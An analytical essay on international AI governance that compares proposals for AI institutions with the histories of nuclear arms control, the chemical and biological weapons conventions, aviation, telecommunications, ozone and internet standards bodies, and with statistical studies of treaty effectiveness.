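President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), his speech of 14 June, Baruch kept the international authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, which no country could escape by using its veto in the Security Council. Baruch argued that a government might have a bomb within a year of seizing one of the Authority's plants, which left too little time for long debates. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

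Zaidi and Dafoe call this order of steps a hidden American veto. The plan would have begun with a survey of Soviet uranium, so the United States could have learned a valuable secret and then withdrawn before giving up many of its own. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the state of its research and the size of its uranium reserves, and that the plan required it to show both at the start.

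Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed disarmament first. A treaty would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. The United States would have given up its bombs before a system existed to check that other countries were not making them.

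The veto probably mattered least, although it attracted the most attention. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse anyway. The only real sanction was the threat of war, which did not depend on a vote.

The Commission adopted Baruch's plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. But the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the plan had effectively failed by early 1947.

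According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, documents from Stalin's files show that he agreed in November 1946 to propose permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, after his foreign minister reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for not addressing international control. This does not show that he wanted a deal, since he had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in August 1945, and the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

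Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was overdetermined, meaning that it had several causes at once. American officials wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe and expected to keep their monopoly for many years. Inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have exposed secrets that Stalin thought vital, which is the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of atomic weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

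Gromyko's plan was much narrower than the American plan and failed in the same negotiations, so the history does not show that the American plan failed because it was too broad.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

States own their reactors and enrichment plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that they don't divert material to weapons. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report argued in 1946 that a system much like this would not work. The agency also helps countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation.

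The International Atomic Energy Agency's checks, called safeguards, resemble an audit. As NTI, an American non-profit organisation, explains, each state measures the nuclear material it receives, produces, ships and loses, and reports the figures to the agency. Inspectors compare the report with what they find. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of material, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If inspectors find only 540 kg, they have to decide whether measurement error explains the missing 10 kg. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals help show whether anyone has moved material.

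The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, which is roughly enough for one bomb. The agency reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of that much highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA, 2025). Diversion is harder to detect at large plants. At a plant that handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 percent amounts to 8 kg, or one significant quantity.

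Auditing declared material also reveals little about what a state has not declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside the sites they had been visiting. The International Atomic Energy Agency then drew up an "additional protocol", which gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it.

In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications across 191 states, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. It does this with a few hundred inspectors, about as many as the 1946 consultants wanted for a single plant. However, Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* reports that for 2024 the agency could conclude for only 75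 of 190 states that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could confirm this only for declared material, because it was still looking for signs of undeclared activity.

Iran's refusal to grant access has kept the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from checking its stockpile of enriched uranium. Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA had calculated that the country held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The fate of that uranium has been uncertain since then, according to nuclear-news' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites and out of an enrichment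 plant at Isfahan that it had declared the year before. By then the IAEA, which aims to detect a diversion within a month, had been unable to check the stockpile for 17 months.

The agency can report a state to the Security Council but cannot force it to admit inspectors. Bombing by other governments ended the inspections that had measured the stockpile.

### The hotline, the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

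During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between Washington and Moscow took about half a day to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link, known as the hotline. It limited no weapons and needed no inspectors. Each side could use it to correct the other's mistakes, and neither lost anything by having it.

In August 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had wanted to ban all tests but could not agree on how many inspections would be needed to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States asked for seven a year and the Soviet Union offered two or three, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union each then carried out more tests than they had before the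 treaty, all of them underground. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development of weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, has more members and more elaborate terms. The five countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire any, and to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to helping one another develop it. Preventing the spread of bombs belongs to scope 2, but reaching agreement also required a commitment to share nuclear technology.

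President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, while North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

The gap between the 25 nuclear states Kennedy warned of and today's nine does not measure the treaty's effect, because his warning was not a forecast of what would happen without a treaty. American protection also gave Japan and West Germany less reason to build bombs, and American pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. Statistical studies try to separate these influences from the treaty's effect.

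### Limits between Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union also negotiated limits on their own nuclear forces. By the 1970s each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, so neither expected to gain much from a few hundred extra missiles. The table includes the 1963 test ban for comparison.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | What followed |
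| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Detection from a distance | Testing moved underground |
| SALT interim agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Both sides put more warheads on each missile |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Missile defences, to two sites each | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
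| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (1987) | All land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors on site | The parties destroyed 2,692 missiles; the United States withdrew in 2019 |
| New START (in force 2011) | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Up to 18 inspections a year, data exchanges and satellites | Expired in February 2026 |

The 1972 agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites because neither side would admit inspectors to its missile bases. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile, so the negotiators limited launchers. The two countries then competed by adding warheads, and their combined stockpile peaked at more than 60,000 in 1986. The treaty limiting missile defences was still useful, because each side could rely on its power to retaliate without building ever more missiles to get past the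 other's defences.

Inspectors gained access to missile bases only at the end of the Cold War. Under the New START treaty, they carried out more than 300 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the treaty's limits.

When the treaty expired, the two countries had no bilateral limit on these forces for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits in place, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). In late September the Kremlin complained that talks were overdue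 (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

China has less reason to accept a limit. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). An equal ceiling near the present American level would do little to restrain China, while a freeze would preserve its disadvantage. President Trump said China had offered to stop building if the United States cut its arsenal by 2,000 weapons, and that this was hard for him to do.

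Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that they gave no timetable and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. The main rivals thus agree publicly that they must avoid nuclear war, but they still have no treaty that limits their largest weapons.

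### The biological and chemical conventions

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar aim to the Biological Weapons Convention but much stronger machinery for enforcing it.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force since | 1975 | 1997 |
| States parties | 190 | 193 |
| Reports by members | Annual reports that many members do not send | Compulsory declarations of weapons and relevant industry |
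| Permanent staff | A support unit of a few people | About 500, including inspectors |
| Destruction under international inspection | None | All 72,304 tonnes of declared chemical agents, completed in 2023 |

The Soviet Union helped to write the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. Its secret programme employed tens of thousands of people, many in institutes that claimed to do civilian research, and prepared anthrax and smallpox for use as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The convention did not provide for inspectors, and other governments argued about the cause until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

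A treaty without inspectors can also leave an honest party under suspicion. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991.

The chemical convention works more like a system of safeguards. Members declare their weapons, inspectors watch them being destroyed, and ordinary factories that handle certain chemicals must report to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors make about 240 visits to industry in a normal year. They look for forbidden activity but don't license factories or decide how much they may produce, so the convention remains at scope 2 even though it reaches deep into civilian industry.

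Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017 sarin killed people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and within seven months a joint team from the OPCW and the United Nations blamed the Syrian government. Russia then vetoed an extension of the team's mandate. International investigators established responsibility much faster than anyone had after Sverdlovsk, but they could not punish Syria.

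The comparison suggests that inspectors help, though it does not isolate their effect. Chemical weapons are easier to monitor because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent and specialised plants to make it, whereas a small sample of bacteria can multiply in equipment that also makes vaccines. The biological convention was also in force during the last years of the Cold War, while the chemical one took effect when the United States and Russia already wanted to destroy most of their chemical stocks.

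During the 1990s, governments tried to add inspections to the biological convention. The United States rejected the draft agreement in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. The chemical convention goes further than that draft by letting any member demand an inspection at short notice almost anywhere in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's first 25 years.

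### What the cases suggest about scope and strength

Every arrangement that took effect was narrower than the 1946 plan, which suggests that rivals are more likely to agree to minimal oversight than to comprehensive oversight. But negotiators often chose a limit because they could verify it, and rivals then continued the arms race through what the treaty left out, such as underground tests and extra warheads. Advocates of a narrow rule for AI would have to show that developers could not reach the same dangerous capability in a way the rule did not cover.

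Some agreements with a narrow purpose still required extensive inspection. The most thorough systems, those for nuclear material and chemicals, put inspectors in civilian plants. The two most widely accepted nuclear institutions also offered benefits. A government that expected only restrictions from an AI agreement might ask for similar benefits, which would add part of the comprehensive agenda to the agreement.

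None of these arrangements could compel a great power to comply. The United States withdrew from two of the treaties in the table, Russia suspended a third, and the Soviet Union cheated on the biological convention until its own collapse. The treaties lasted while both governments preferred them to having no treaty. They therefore offer no example of the enforcement that a night-watchman authority would need.

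### Luck, deterrence and the small number of cases

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weak evidence that arms control works. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent each year, the world would still have had about a 45 percent chance of avoiding one for 80 years. Even at 3 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one would have been about 9 percent.

In some of the near misses, luck rather than a treaty helped prevent disaster. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts, an officer named Vasili Arkhipov persuaded the captain not to fire the torpedo. In September 1983, twenty years after the hotline was set up, a Soviet warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, guessed correctly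 that it was a false alarm.

Fear of retaliation may explain both the lack of war and the treaties, since two governments that could destroy each other had good reason to avoid fighting and to limit the risks. The agreements may therefore have been more a result of stability than a cause of it. Governments also find it easiest to ban weapons they don't much want. In 1969, when the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons, President Nixon gave up its biological weapons, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature.

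The cases are also very few, and they are not independent, because the same two governments negotiated most of them. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the 1946 attempt as a single observation whose outcome one large shock might have changed. They recommend studying how officials reasoned instead of relying on the final result, though historians know much less about the Soviet side.

### Where AI differs

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works often mention that AI is mostly software, that private companies lead its development, that it changes very quickly, and that no event like Hiroshima has produced broad agreement about its dangers.

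The first difference undermines the 1946 plan's main assumption. Barnard and colleagues thought control was possible because every route to a bomb began with uranium, and wrote that the problem would be vastly more difficult if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, and studies of how to monitor them start from that comparison. But chips give off no radiation, and someone who steals a trained model can copy it without mining or enriching anything.

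AI may also lack the stable point that made Cold War limits possible. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious level at which more capability stops being useful. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of weapons. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability would mean.

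Private ownership also makes AI harder to oversee. Governments controlled nearly all nuclear work in the 1940s and could have transferred it to an international authority. Companies in many industries already earn money from AI, so a similar transfer today would take a valuable business from them and disrupt their customers. An AI ban modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention would also need declarations from many more kinds of firm than the convention does.

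Not every difference makes AI harder to control. Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and that their interests are less directly opposed. Hatz also cites Baker's argument that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons, provided governments focus on hardware and develop the methods early.

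Hatz argues that nuclear history can be useful even where its institutions should not be copied. Among the works she reviews, most that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress the model's limits, including the agency's trouble with enforcement. But the early proposals for nuclear control also show that governments will sometimes consider ideas that would normally sound absurd. In 1946, less than a year after bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States officially proposed to give up its atomic bombs, although no other country had any.

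## Case studies of international technical bodies

In 1943, three years before Baruch's speech, the political scientist David Mitrany described how states could cooperate without first disarming. His pamphlet *A Working Peace System* proposed that states hand particular tasks, such as managing transport or currency exchange, to specialised international bodies. Political scientists call this functionalism, because each body has authority only over its function. Mitrany admired the Tennessee Valley Authority, the dam-building agency that David Lilienthal headed.

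Rosenboim (2013), in *From the Private to the Public and Back Again*, reports that Mitrany blamed the League of Nations' failure on an attempt to impose legal rules on states that cared more about their immediate interests. He expected a world federation to repeat the faults of the state on a larger scale. Like Hayek, he feared that a powerful federal authority would enforce policies without popular consent. States would remain sovereign under his scheme, and private companies would help run it. He advised the multinational Unilever on international politics from 1943 until he retired in 1960.

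Functionalism takes the opposite approach to war from minimal oversight. Mitrany proposed international bodies that would each manage the ordinary business of one field, in the hope that states used to working together would have less reason to fight. Each body would operate at scope 3 within its field. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?* ("What remains of international functionalism?") objects that Mitrany put too much faith in common needs and so implied that experts could settle political conflicts by debating them.

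### Telegraph and radio

In the early days of the telegraph, a clerk at the border often had to write out an incoming message and hand it to a colleague from the next country, who sent it on over a different system. In 1865 twenty European states agreed in Paris on a common code and common rules for charges, and founded the International Telegraph Union. It later took on telephones and radio, and in the 1930s became the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

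Every three or four years, the member governments of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) revise the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty that divides radio frequencies among uses such as broadcasting, aviation and mobile phones. The ITU also publishes technical standards, but most are recommendations that take effect when manufacturers or national laws adopt them. The ITU cannot punish anyone, but governments usually follow the regulations because a station that interferes with another on the same frequency can disrupt its own service too.

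That incentive disappears when a government wants to cause interference. The Soviet Union jammed foreign radio broadcasts for much of the Cold War. In 2024 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board traced interference with several European satellite networks to ground stations in Russia, but it could only ask Russia to stop.

### Aviation safety

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which grew out of a 1944 conference in Chicago, sets minimum standards for matters such as pilot licences and aircraft maintenance. Its council of 36 states adopts the standards by a two-thirds vote. A member that cannot meet a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ.

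The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits governments and leaves it to them to inspect airlines. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate aviation laws and enough trained inspectors, and it publishes the results. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that ICAO's standards get their force from countries with large aviation markets. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses for itself whether a foreign regulator meets the standards, and can keep that country's airlines out of the United States if the regulator does not. China and the European Union have related policies.

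In 2021, the FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating. Mexican airlines could keep their existing American routes but could not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the higher rating in 2023. The FAA's rating programme began in 1992, seven years before ICAO made its own audits compulsory, so the United States was enforcing the common standards before ICAO had a general way to check them.

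This pressure works best on countries that need access to foreign markets. In 2025 ICAO's council found that Russia had violated international air law when a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. Russia rejected the finding. The Chicago Convention also excludes military, customs and police aircraft, so ICAO's safety system has never covered air forces.

### The ozone layer

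The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. It first covered eight substances, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The first version required members to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later agreements brought almost complete bans.

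Under the Montreal Protocol, three expert panels review the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years. Members can then tighten the limits on a listed chemical through an "adjustment", which binds every member six months after notification, without new ratifications. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, provided it includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. This lets members update limits quickly as the science changes, while states keep control over which chemicals the treaty covers.

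The protocol also gave countries reasons to join. Members could not trade the listed chemicals with non-members. Developing countries got extra time to comply and, from the early 1990s, money from a special fund. American companies that faced restrictions at home wanted their foreign competitors to face them too, which Trager and colleagues cite as a likely reason American industry supported the protocol.

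Cheating still happened. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there took action. The scientists did not need to enter Chinese factories, because CFCs mix into the atmosphere, which anyone can sample.

### Internet standards

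Most of the internet's basic technical rules come from bodies that governments do not run. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) lets anyone take part and decides by "rough consensus" instead of counting votes. It publishes its standards for free, and nobody is legally required to follow them. Companies follow them because a device that used its own rules could not exchange data with the rest of the network. Another private body, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), coordinates the domain name system so that an address leads to the same place everywhere.

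Trager and colleagues note that ICANN has worked well, but that states and others often accuse it of lacking legitimate oversight. Until 2016, ICANN managed part of the internet's domain name system under a contract with the US government, an arrangement many other governments resented.

Voluntary standards spread slowly when the first adopters have to spend money well before they benefit. The Internet Engineering Task Force published a new addressing system, IPv6, in the 1990s because the old one had too few addresses. Almost thirty years later, only about half of Google's users connect through it. An operator that switches has to keep supporting the old system until nearly everyone else has switched.

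### Whether narrow mandates grew

Three of these four arrangements took on tasks that their founders had not given them. The telegraph union moved into each new form of communication. ICAO adopted standards for aircraft noise in 1971 and, after a wave of hijackings, for security in 1974. In 2016 it added a scheme to offset airlines' carbon emissions.

The Montreal Protocol moved furthest from its original purpose. Manufacturers replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't deplete the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) gives this as an example of separate treaties working against each other, since the protocol encouraged the use of gases that climate policy was meant to reduce. In 2016 members adopted the Kigali Amendment, which limits HFCs. The protocol took on climate as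 well because it already had the experts, the fund and the trade rules.

The attempt to extend the ITU's authority to the internet largely failed, and the IETF and ICANN carried on as before. In December 2012 governments met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telephone and data traffic. Russia and several allies wanted governments to have more say over how the internet assigned names and numbers. They dropped the boldest proposals, but the final text mentioned network security and spam, and a non-binding resolution gave the ITU a part in discussing the internet's future. Of the 144 countries entitled to sign, 89 did. The United States, Britain, Japan and most of the European Union refused, partly because they feared the new language would help governments control online content.

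Mandates therefore grow even in well-run bodies with modest powers, which supports the common fear that minimal oversight won't stay minimal. But in these cases growth required the consent of governments, and those that objected could stay out. An authority strong enough to stop a great power from going to war might not need consent to widen its own role, and these cases provide no evidence about how it would behave.

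### Compatibility and cheating

Some of these bodies help members coordinate on compatible systems, while others deal with cheating. Suppose two telegraph offices benefit only if they use the same code. They may disagree about whose code to adopt, but once one has chosen, the other would only lose by choosing differently, so the agreement needs no inspectors.

Suppose instead that two countries make a harmful chemical and face the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss for AI. Each gets 3 if both stop, but 4 if it alone continues. If a country that has stopped can use a trade ban to impose a loss of more than 1 on one that has not, continuing alone is worth less than 3, so each prefers to stop as long as the other does. But if neither has stopped, neither imposes the ban, and each still prefers to continue.

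A treaty's trade penalties work only once enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators therefore delayed its start until countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the substances it controls had ratified it.

AI presents both kinds of problem. Developers benefit from common ways to connect models to other software, and they can often agree on these without governments. In December 2025, Anthropic gave its Model Context Protocol, which links AI models to outside tools and data, to a new foundation it had set up with OpenAI and Block. Research by von Ingersleben, cited in LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, found that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, but their governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones.

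Limits on dangerous AI capabilities, and safety precautions that slow developers down, are comparable to restrictions on CFCs. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) argue that national standards are a promising way to govern how people use AI but work less well when countries are racing to develop it. They found no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. CFCs, however, had substitutes and little military value, and they could be detected in the atmosphere. A secret AI training run leaves no comparable trace in other countries.

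The breadth of a mandate is therefore a poor guide to how easily states will accept it. Mitrany's approach has succeeded with many detailed rules for ordinary business because states had little to gain from breaking them. Minimal oversight would require fewer rules, but it would concentrate on the activities where states would gain most from cheating.

### One body or many

States must also decide whether to put all their rules for AI in one institution. This choice is separate from scope, since several bodies could together manage almost everything, or a single body could have only one task.

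Cihon and colleagues compared a central body with many separate ones before large AI models attracted much diplomatic attention. A central body has more political weight and costs less to take part in, which matters most to poor countries that cannot send experts to dozens of meetings. Their main example of political weight is the World Trade Organization, whose rules are so powerful that environmental treaty negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them.

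Central bodies are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent. The trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree to a cut of 38 percent. Once established, a central body may also fail to adapt, or a powerful industry may capture it. If it performs badly without collapsing, it can prevent something better from replacing it.

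When several bodies cover the same issue, governments can take it to whichever one suits them, a practice called forum shopping. Rich countries did this when they moved talks on intellectual property away from a UN trade body that developing countries preferred. In 2012, the countries that wanted the ITU to have more influence over the internet were trying something similar. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than many scattered ones, but a badly designed one might be worse than none. They suggested watching whether existing bodies learned to work together before building a new one, and adding clauses that would make any new institution expire or renegotiate its rules.

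*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) first identifies eight functions that need performing, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as computing power, and then groups them into four possible institutions. Several contributors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such institutions would affect. The table adds the scope each institution would need.

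| Proposed institution | Existing models | What it would do | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commission on Frontier AI | The UN's climate science panel | Seek scientific agreement on risks and opportunities | None, since it only advises |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | ICAO and the IAEA | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps check compliance | Usually 3 |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries | Develop or buy advanced AI and widen access to it | 4 |
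| AI Safety Project | CERN, the particle physics laboratory | Carry out joint research on safety | None, since it makes no rules |

The institutions could support one another. A government might accept safety rules in return for access to the Collaborative's models, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with nuclear energy. But Ho and colleagues warn that sharing powerful general-purpose models could also spread dangerous capabilities. They also expect the Governance Organization to have trouble deciding which systems to cover, because a model that was among the most advanced a year ago may now be outdated and widely available. States could partly solve this by following the Montreal Protocol's adjustment process, agreeing once on the kind of limit and letting a qualified majority update its level, though states with leading AI companies would have to accept that others could outvote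 them.

LawAI reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and found that many took too little account of how far world politics had changed since the organisations they were modelled on were created. States now more often extend existing bodies or make informal agreements. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that several overlapping institutions would govern AI instead of one. The UN has since created a scientific panel and a separate dialogue on AI, which fits that prediction.

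### Certifying national regulators

Trager and colleagues based a detailed proposal for civilian AI on the aviation model. States would agree on minimum standards, mainly for advanced models that could threaten public safety, and write them into their own laws. National regulators would then license or otherwise supervise companies. A new International AI Organization would certify countries after checking that they had adopted the standards and could enforce them.

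Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips. In the strongest version, a country would have to impose these restrictions to keep its own certificate. States usually find it hard to coordinate sanctions, but this rule would make sanctions the default, and states would have to coordinate to waive them.

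The design reduces the risk that inspections reveal too much, because foreign inspectors would examine a government's regulator and only the regulator would see inside its companies. But everyone would have to trust governments to supervise companies they may want to see win. Auditors could look at results as well as laws, as the Financial Action Task Force does when it rates countries on how well they prevent money laundering. Even so, a capable regulator in a country with excellent laws can ignore a violation in one important case.

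The market penalty is also harder to apply to AI than to aviation. An airliner has to land at an airport, where officials can turn it away, but software can cross borders without inspection. Trager and colleagues accept that export controls would have to change to deal with this. As companies use AI to write software and design products, a ban on anything with uncertified AI in its supply chain would affect a growing share of world trade. Few countries could afford to impose it on the United States or China. If those two countries didn't join, the remaining members might lack the economic weight that made the Montreal Protocol's trade rules effective.

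Certification would put the organisation at scope 3, even if its standards aimed only at preventing disasters, because every country would have to supervise ordinary development to earn a certificate. The organisation would not have to set the pace of AI development or share out the profits.

The proposal also needs capable national regulators. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) counted seven jurisdictions with government bodies of this general type, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. These bodies gave governments experts who could test advanced models, but apart from the EU's AI Office, most were research and evaluation bodies that could not license or punish companies.

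Military AI is the largest gap. Trager and colleagues started with civilian systems because private companies led the field and arms control tends to be slow, and they hoped that civilian rules would later serve as a testing ground for military ones. So far, national laws mostly treat civilian and military AI separately. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security recur across the countries it studied, and that governments often do not publish the rules that apply instead. ICAO could leave out air forces without making airliners less safe because fighter jets and passenger planes are different machines, but a government could adapt a certified civilian AI model for war without an auditor seeing the result.

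Robert Trager, who helped to write the 2023 proposals, returned to this problem with Emery-Xu and Jordan a year later. They describe four ways to govern AI in the hands of armed forces:

- a non-proliferation treaty combined with norms about use;
- intrusive monitoring of development in every country;
- an international monopoly on the most advanced AI;
- dominance by whichever state or group gets far enough ahead.

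Only the first option has a strong precedent among agreements between many states, and it may work less well for AI than for nuclear weapons because software spreads easily. Monitoring would require great powers to accept inspections of a kind they have refused before. It would be especially hard for cyber weapons, which lose most of their value once a rival knows what they are. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore want governments to reconsider an international monopoly. A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring, for much the same reason that Lilienthal's consultants gave in 1946, but states would have to give up far more sovereignty than Mitrany asked.

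## Statistical studies of treaties

Governments have made more than 250,000 international treaties, and the ones historians write about are rarely typical. Studies of many treaties at once can show how treaties usually turn out and whether members behave differently from similar countries that did not join.

### Whether treaties achieve their aims

The broadest study of this kind took ten years. Steven Hoffman, the lawyer and professor of global health who led it, says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that his team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, the analysis covered 53 treaties, and only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail for the team to combine their results. *International law's effects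 on health and its social determinants*, the plan the team published beforehand, lists the comparisons it intended to make, including those between policy fields and between enforcement mechanisms. That makes it less likely that the team picked out striking comparisons afterwards.

In results published in 2022, treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that in these other fields, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. Enforcement included imposing financial sanctions on members or expelling them. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

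This looks bad for an AI treaty that would rely on inspection without penalties. But oversight varies widely, from the committees that usually monitor human rights treaties by reading governments' reports to the nuclear inspectors who measure uranium. Self-reporting is a weak check in health as well. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, a 2025 comment on the new pandemic agreement, notes that critics routinely question governments' annual self-assessments of epidemic readiness because these are easy to manipulate.

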